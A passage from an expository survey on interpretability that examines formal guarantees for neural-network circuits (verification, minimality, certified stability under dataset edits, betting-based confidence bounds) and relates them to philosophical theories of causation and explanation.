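| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ | Exponentially many in the worst case |

(The paper's own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is v₁ to v₅. But removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too.)

To find a quasi-minimal circuit, we order the components and use binary search to find a point where removing everything before it is harmless but removing one more is not. To find a locally minimal circuit, we go through the components repeatedly, removing any that we can remove harmlessly, until a full pass removes nothing.

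A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the toy network, since v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. The paper proves that the joint check on inputs and patches is monotonic if the patch region contains the input region and the activations are "closed under concatenation". The latter condition means that for any two inputs, some single input gives one part of the network the values it takes on the first input and another part the values it takes on the second input.

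The earlier majority network violates this condition, because its hidden units P and Q can each be 1 but never on the same input. Deeper networks are unlikely to satisfy it either, because each layer's values depend on the layer before. So the circuits in the experiments may not be subset-minimal, but the proof that they agree with the network doesn't depend on this condition.

The method for finding cardinally minimal circuits also assumes monotonicity. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, just as every sufficient set of independent inputs contains at least one member of each actual cause. For example, in the majority classifier on (1,1,1), the smallest sets that contain a member of each of the three causes are the smallest sufficient sets.

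The algorithm collects blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and computes the smallest set that contains at least one component from each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, and if the set passes verification, it is a smallest circuit. Even the digit network has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, so the search can take thousands of verifications per image. In some runs, the single pass had already found a circuit whose size matched this lower bound.

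### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Verification takes a circuit and asks whether it matches the network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask instead whether the discovery method would have found the same circuit with slightly different data. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the dataset by deleting each example with probability p.
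2. Find a circuit from each subset.
3. For each component, count the share of these circuits that include it.
4. Keep the component if its share is confidently above a threshold q, and rule it out if the share is confidently below 1 − q. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

Suppose someone then makes r edits to the dataset, each of which adds, deletes or replaces one example. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove every edited example, and the discovery method gets the same subset as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above q stays above one half if

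pʳ ≥ 1.5 − q.

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and q = 0.95. One edit can lower a share from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority, but two edits could lower it to 0.31. The guarantee therefore covers a single edit to a set of 50 images.

Anani and colleagues state the guarantee as "the certified circuit provably remains unchanged", but their proof shows only that each component keeps its majority. Suppose a discovery method selects a component unless one particular misleading image is present. On a dataset without that image, the method selects the component in every subset. If we add the image, 40% of the subsets will contain it, so the method will select the component in only 60% of them. That is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the procedure now abstains and the circuit has changed after one edit. The proof does rule out a component moving from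 certified membership to certified exclusion.

The large guarantees reported for GPT-2 Small, which cover up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts, deserve some caution. They use p = 0.99, so a subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets should be empty. A component could reach the required share of at least 85% only if the program also selected it from empty subsets or skipped those subsets, and skipping them would change the calculation above.

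In the experiments, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits on IOI prompts with 58% fewer connections. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits labelled 95% of ordinary test images correctly with about a third of the channels, while the best uncertified ones labelled 83% correctly with 70% of the channels. Certification took little extra computation because the program scored each image once and reused the scores. Processing all 1,000 subsets took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 second for one ordinary circuit.

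But the accuracy figures for images are weak evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%, whereas a faithful circuit would have scored about the same as the network. The certified circuits also scored 98% on pictures of objects that none of the network's labels cover.

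Even a perfect certificate of stability would not show that a circuit is correct. For example, patching units one at a time misses two units that can replace each other. It would miss them on every subset, so every vote would be to leave them out. The resulting circuit would be as stable as possible but would fail because it lacks both units.

### Bounds that stay valid when the analyst keeps looking

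Asiaee keeps the familiar averages but puts reliable error bars on them. The quantity to estimate is

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ],

where X is a random input, I is a random intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), Y is 1 when the network and the simpler model disagree after a swap, so IIA is 1 − θ. For patching, Y is the share of the original behaviour that the patch recovers, with anything above 1 counted as 1. That cut-off makes a circuit that triples the model's logit difference look perfect.

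The usual fixed-sample bound assumes that the analyst chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every run and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled. One remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability γ among all possible stopping points, giving

γₙ = 6γ / (π²n²)

to a stop after n runs. These amounts add up to γ, so with probability at least 1 − γ all the intervals are correct at once. At 95% confidence, the interval after 5,000 runs is ±0.046, compared with ±0.019 for an analyst who had committed to exactly 5,000.

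A better remedy uses imaginary bets to test whether the true average could be m. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each result. Each result Y multiplies the money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the gambler chooses λ before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ. We can therefore reject m as soon as the money reaches 1/γ.

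Suppose we want to rule out a disagreement rate of 10%, and the simpler model agrees with the network every time. With λ = −1/2, the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05. The money passes 20, the level for 95% confidence, after 62 agreements. In the experiments, when the simpler model was identical to the network, betting took 64 runs to certify an IIA of at least 90%, and the first remedy took 889. Betting reduces the number of runs most when results vary little.

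Asiaee reports that betting reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 10–30. For a digit classifier with half of one layer's 512 units removed, certifying an IIA of at least 90% took 64 runs instead of 1,141. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, a circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97.2% of the behaviour on average, and certifying at least 90% took 102 runs instead of 1,875. To check the method's validity, Asiaee repeated an experiment 500 times, looking at the result after every ten samples and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the repetitions.

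These certificates apply only to the stated interventions. One simplified digit classifier had an IIA of 98.4% when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 55.9% when the chance was 50%. At 50%, no simplified classifier in the main comparison reached an IIA of 90%.

The method also lets the analyst concentrate on interventions where the simplification seems likely to fail. To keep the average correct, an intervention drawn twice as often as under the stated distribution counts half as much. The analyst mixes these targeted draws with ordinary ones so that no single result gets a very large weight. Targeting doesn't seem to save runs. In one test, showing that a poor simplification had an IIA below 70% took a median of 88 runs with ordinary random sampling and 118 with sampling guided by past failures. Certifying a good simplification took a median of 1,217 runs with ordinary sampling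 and 3,800 with guided sampling. Targeted sampling may still be useful for collecting failures to study.

Choosing the best of K candidates requires only a small change. Each candidate gets a failure probability of γ/K, so the money in its test has to reach K/γ. With 1,000 candidates, the required run of agreements rises from 62 to 203.

### Which guarantee covers which error

| Method | What it bounds | Where the bound applies | Main assumptions | Largest models tested |
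|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Largest difference between the circuit's output and the network's | Every input or patched value in a small region around one to three images | The verifier finishes in time; the two strongest grades of minimality also need monotonicity | Image network with 72 filters |
| Anani and colleagues | Change in a component's share of the votes | Every dataset within r edits of the original | Independent deletions; a discovery method that ignores the order of examples | ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small |
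| Asiaee | Average score | The stated distributions of inputs and interventions | Random draws with known probabilities; scores between 0 and 1 | GPT-2 Small |

Asiaee's method is the easiest to apply to a large language model because, like other sampling tests, it needs no more runs for a larger model. It can also bound how often a circuit's error exceeds some limit, if we set Y to 1 when it does and to 0 otherwise. If no run exceeds the limit, the method needs about 600 runs to show that fewer than 1% of cases do, and about six million to show that fewer than one in a million do. A proof can exclude even rarer failures, but so far only for small image networks and tiny changes to their inputs.

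## How these explanations relate to philosophical accounts

Philosophers proposed versions of sufficiency, necessity and tolerance for error long before researchers tried to explain neural networks. They also found counterexamples to most of these proposals, and many of the counterexamples apply to neural networks too.

### Deriving an output from laws

In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel says that we normally explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular facts. The premises must be true, and the derivation must need at least one law. For example, we can explain why a tight metal lid on a glass jar comes loose in hot water by citing the law that metal expands more than glass when heated, along with the facts that the lid is metal, the jar is glass and the water is hot. Hempel and Oppenheim had set out this account in *Studies in the Logic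 of Explanation* (1948).

Exact sufficiency has the same structure. In the majority classifier, the equation for the output serves as the law, and A = 1 and B = 1 are the facts. Together they imply an output of 1 for any value of C. The equation is hardly a law of nature, though, because it describes only one classifier.

A valid derivation can also include facts that don't matter. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) discusses a standard counterexample in which a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. This follows from the true generalisation that men who take the pills don't become pregnant. Requiring the set of facts to be minimal removes the pills from the explanation. A derivation can run from effect to cause as well. If A is 1, B is 0 and the majority classifier outputs 1, then C must be 1, but the output didn't cause C to be 1. Halpern's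 definition avoids this because it sets values by intervention, and setting the output doesn't change C.

Hempel also allowed an inductive kind of explanation, in which the laws are statistical and make the event highly probable instead of certain. A δ-sufficient set is very similar and has the same main problem, which is that the event may be highly probable even without the cited facts. The single dark pixel in the brain scan raised the probability of "no tumour" only from 99% to 99.01%. Wesley Salmon, who later recounted this debate in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, proposed asking instead whether a fact changes the probability. By that test, the pixel is almost irrelevant. The test also picks out facts that make the actual output less likely, such as A = 1 on (1,0,0).

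But statistical relevance is still a kind of correlation. The majority classifier ignores the input D, but D counts as relevant because it always equals the output. The usual remedy is to drop any factor that makes no difference to the probability of the output once we know the others. D makes no difference once we know A, B and C, but the same is true of A, B and C once we know D. We therefore can't work out from the probabilities which inputs the classifier uses. Changing D by itself shows that the classifier ignores it, because the output stays the same.

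### Chains of dependence

David Lewis based his account of causation on necessity, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. This is Halpern's counterfactual condition (AC2) with no contingency. Lewis counted an event as a cause if a chain of such dependences leads from it to the outcome.

A chain of dependence shows that Suzy's throw is a cause when Billy is only a backup, who throws if Suzy doesn't. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, but her hit depended on her throw, and the shattering depended on her hit because Billy had not thrown by then. When both of them throw, Billy's stone would have hit if Suzy's had missed, so the shattering doesn't depend even on her hit, and there is no such chain. With Halpern's contingencies, her throw correctly counts as a cause in both cases.

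Chains of dependence also make causes depend on the choice of variables. In the majority network with hidden units, no single input passes the but-for test on (1,1,1). But the output depends on unit Q, which is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, and Q depends on A. So A = 1 becomes a cause under Lewis's definition, as it did under Halpern's.

Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Hitchcock and Woodward picture this history as lines running up a page to the event, which is a point at the top. A derivation of the event from laws covers one horizontal slice of the page, and we can add to it by describing what lies above and below that slice. An attribution graph describes these other parts of the page for a network. A set of input pixels is a slice at the very bottom.

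### Mackie's house fire

When investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire, they don't think it was sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. They don't think it was necessary either, since an overturned stove could have started a fire. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, proposed that they mean something in between. The short circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was unnecessary but sufficient, or an INUS condition for short. More formally, A is an INUS condition of P if

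P happens exactly when (A and X) or Y,

for some X and Y, where neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

The majority classifier outputs 1 exactly when (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C). A = 1 is therefore an INUS condition of an output of 1, with B = 1 as X and the other two pairs as Y. An INUS condition is a member of a minimal sufficient set, but Mackie's strict definition also requires that the set have other members and that another sufficient condition exist.

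Mackie thought that "A caused P" usually also implies that A was present, that the rest of its sufficient condition was present, and that no sufficient condition without A was present. On (1,1,0), A and B are the only sufficient pair present, so A = 1 meets all three requirements and caused the output. On (1,1,1), B and C are sufficient without A, so A = 1 fails the last requirement. B, C and every pair fail it too, so on this account nothing about the inputs caused the output. Suzy's throw also fails it, because Billy's throw was sufficient too.

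Halpern's verdict on (1,1,1) seems much better. He counts each pair of inputs as an actual cause, so each input is part of two causes. Mackie did say that these requirements are not the whole meaning of every causal claim, and that a cause may be redundant in special cases.

They do work when one fact belongs to every sufficient condition present. In Mackie's example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper is injured, so he can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Losing his batting or missing the catch would each have been enough to lose the match, but the injury was part of both, so it caused the defeat. Similarly, if a classifier outputs 1 exactly when A = 1 and at least one of B and C is 1, then A = 1 belongs to both minimal sufficient sets for the input (1,1,1), and changing A changes the output.

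The formula also fails to distinguish cause from effect. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) treats the formula as an account of what causal claims mean in a world that already contains physical causal connections. In a network, the equations supply those connections.

### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, dropped the requirement that explanations cite laws. On this account, an explanation shows how an outcome depends on other things, using generalisations that hold under some interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation that predicts a plant's height from the amounts of water and fertiliser it gets. The equation has exceptions, such as when the water comes from a hose powerful enough to damage the plant. It still explains the height to a small degree, because it correctly predicts how much taller or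 shorter the plant would have been with a different amount of water.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account is the closest philosophical match to patching and to Halpern's test for a cause, but it fits sufficiency less well. They require at least one intervention that changes the outcome, and they point out that almost any true generalisation survives changes to irrelevant things, such as the price of tea in China. If we know only that A = 1 and B = 1 guarantee an output of 1, we know that C doesn't matter but not what would have produced a 0.

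Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, takes the opposite view and measures an explanation by the range of circumstances it identifies as leaving the outcome unchanged. By that measure, a smaller sufficient set is better because it leaves more inputs free. In the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, a sufficient set of 251 covers 2⁷⁴⁹ combinations of input values, while one of 502 covers only 2⁴⁹⁸. Halpern's definition of explanation, with its sufficiency and necessity conditions, requires some of each kind of information.

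### A worse explanation, or an answer to a narrower question?

Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. A deeper explanation may be more accurate, cover a wider range of interventions, or include something that a shallower one took for granted. For example, Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height on Earth. Newton's laws also give the time on Mars, because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables.

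On this account, we can describe an approximate explanation in two ways. "The output equals A" is inaccurate as an explanation of the whole majority classifier, because it is wrong on two of the eight inputs. If someone asks only about the four inputs where B and C differ, the same explanation is completely accurate but rather shallow, and the majority rule improves on it much as Newton's laws improve on Galileo's.

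The second description is available only if somebody can say what the narrower question is. A = 1 preserves an output of 1 with probability 3/4, and adding "unless B and C are both 0" makes the claim exact. When a tool returns a 0.95-sufficient set of pixels, nobody has a list of the exceptions, so we can't rewrite the claim like this. It is simply a less accurate explanation. (Accuracy and depth can also conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward mention economic theories that are more illuminating than detailed descriptions of particular markets but get more of the details wrong.)

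Hitchcock and Woodward also rule out generalisations that are right only at scattered points. We could add a term to Galileo's law that is zero at a few chosen heights and large everywhere else. The new law would be correct at those heights, but it would explain nothing, because it would fail for heights very close to the actual one. They suggest requiring an explanation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values.

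ReX's blank background is too far from the original photograph to test this. The verified circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* satisfy a version of it, but only in tiny neighbourhoods.

An explanation is also shallower if its predictions depend on how we intervene. For example, watering a plant makes it taller, but not by much if we pour on a whole season's water on the last day. Similarly, a circuit that is faithful when we patch in activations from another prompt, but not when we patch in average activations, is a shallower explanation than one that is faithful in both cases.

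If depth were all that mattered, however, the best explanation of a network's output would be the network itself, because its equations give exact answers to every such question. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that early interventionist theories, including Hitchcock and Woodward's, seem unable to show that a high-level explanation is ever better than a low-level one. Anyone who thinks that "the network computes the majority" explains more than a list of weights has to value something besides depth, such as simplicity.

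### When a false model explains

Scientists often accept falsehoods for the sake of simplicity. For example, they use the ideal gas law to explain how gases behave, even though it assumes that molecules never interact. Philosophers call these deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and they disagree about which ones are legitimate.

Michael Strevens thinks that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Setting the interactions between molecules to zero, for example, signals that they don't matter. Catherine Elgin likewise argues that a model can convey understanding by being obviously false in the right places. Angela Potochnik also allows idealisations to distort factors that do make a difference. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share food by modelling an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both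 affect how traits spread in real bats, but the model leaves them out so that we can see the long-term benefit of sharing.

An approximate explanation that gives A = 1 as the reason for an output of 1 leaves out B and C, even though they make a difference when both are 0. Strevens's rule seems to forbid this omission, while Potochnik's view allows it if the influence of A is the pattern we care about.

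*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses these ideas to defend methods like LIME. Critics call LIME's explanations rationalisations because its simple linear model computes a different function from the classifier and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that both complaints also apply to the gas law. LIME simplifies, shows which features make little difference, and focuses on patterns that people can use. For instance, it may ignore the effect of an enormous change to an applicant's existing loans because the effect of a small change in her income is more useful to know.

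This answers the claim that such methods can never give understanding, but it doesn't show that any of them does. Fleisher concedes that anyone can write down a simple false model, that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which feature mattered most, and that successful uses may currently be rare. Fleisher also thinks that when a bank owes an applicant a justification, the reason it gives must be the one that drove the decision.

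In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts the gas law with a bad idealisation from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the assumption. The gas law is also false, but physicists switch to a different equation at high pressure, where it fails. At low pressure, they can add correction terms for interactions between molecules and see that each term contributes less than the last.

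Sullivan proposes several tests for explanations of a model, including whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs. In a comparison Sullivan cites, the best feature-importance method did so only about 85% of the time, and even a perfect match wouldn't show which features mattered.

A better test is to remove any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that does this. For images, this test is Kelly and Chockler's condition on partial maskings, which the small set of pixels from the ladybird photograph would fail.

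A looser version only requires the test to succeed with a probability above some threshold, much like δ. Sullivan thinks this version may be good enough for debugging a model, but not for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision.

The demand for known limits seems right. Some approximations already meet it, such as CausEx_BaB with a limit on the size of causes, or a simple causal model with a rule for which inputs it covers. An explanation that comes only with an average score does not meet it.

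Whether an idealisation is acceptable also depends on what the explanation is for. Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model's decision from recourse, which means telling people what they could do to change it. We may be able to ignore how the features affect one another in the world when we want to understand the decision, but not when we give advice. For example, the "spurious" sets for the network that flags food-benefit cases contained actual causes of the flag but would have been bad advice.

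Geiger and colleagues give a reason to prefer an approximate explanation even when an exact one is available. They regard a computational explanation as a causal explanation whose variables come from an algorithm, and those variables usually represent something. Suppose a network computes the majority of three binary inputs, except on (0,1,1), where a hidden unit responds wrongly and the output is 0 instead of 1. The majority rule is right on seven of the eight inputs, and a rule that includes the exception is right on all eight. But under the exact rule, the unit is doing what it should, so we can say it misrepresents (0,1,1) only if we prefer the less accurate rule. On many philosophical accounts, something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent.

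That preference needs evidence, or we could excuse any failed prediction as the network's mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or that simpler algorithms might predict better. We can test both suggestions, for instance by training the network further and checking whether the exception disappears.

### Why this rather than that

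People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "crow". If someone asks why it didn't choose "magpie", a good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring rather than the beak, feathers and wings, which both birds have. Peter Lipton's rule for such questions is to cite a cause of what happened together with the absence of a corresponding event in the case that didn't happen.

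Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", and so needs no special theory. Lipton replied that a full answer to "why P and not Q?" would have to explain both P and not-Q completely. A complete explanation of a barn fire, for example, would include the presence of oxygen, which someone who asks why the barn burned down doesn't want to hear about.

Germund Hesslow turned this into a test that closely resembles the formal definitions. The test compares the actual case with others, such as other barns that didn't burn. A cause explains the difference if adding it to the comparison cases would have produced the outcome there, and removing it from the actual case would have prevented the outcome. The first condition is sufficiency with the comparison cases as the set K, and the second is the but-for test.

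Suppose the actual input is (1,1,0), where the majority classifier outputs 1, and we compare it with (0,1,0), where it outputs 0. Changing either A or B in the actual input would change the output, so both are causes. But only A explains the difference, because B, like the oxygen, is the same in both cases.

The smallest set is therefore not always the best explanation for a person. If we judge sets only by size, the dropped cigarette and the oxygen count equally, and the smallest set can contain only things the listener already knew. A slightly larger set that includes the surprising fact could be more useful. Choosing by size is reasonable when we know nothing about the listener, but asking what they expected is a much better guide.

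A contrast can also choose between sets of the same size. On (1,1,1), the majority classifier has three minimal sufficient pairs, and the definition does not rank them. Miller discusses questions of the form "why this output now, but that output last time?" If the last input was (0,0,1), the answer is A and B; if it was (1,0,0), the answer is B and C. Miller cites a study in which some intensive-care doctors wanted such comparisons with past patients who had similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

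When several sets are equally small and no contrast is given, a tool returns one of them arbitrarily, and whoever runs it can pick the set that looks best. Sullivan calls this kind of selection explanation hacking. With the tennis photograph, for example, the classifier's owner could leave out the explanation that contains the player's shorts.

Listing every set may be impossible, but they can sometimes all be described briefly, such as "any six votes" in the election with 11 voters. For the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, the description is "the first input and any 250 of the others". This is more informative than any single set of 251, because it shows that the first input belongs to every set, like the wicket-keeper's injury, and that no other input is needed individually. The sets for an image can rarely be described so simply. For the starfish, we can say only that any one of the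 four regions would have been enough.
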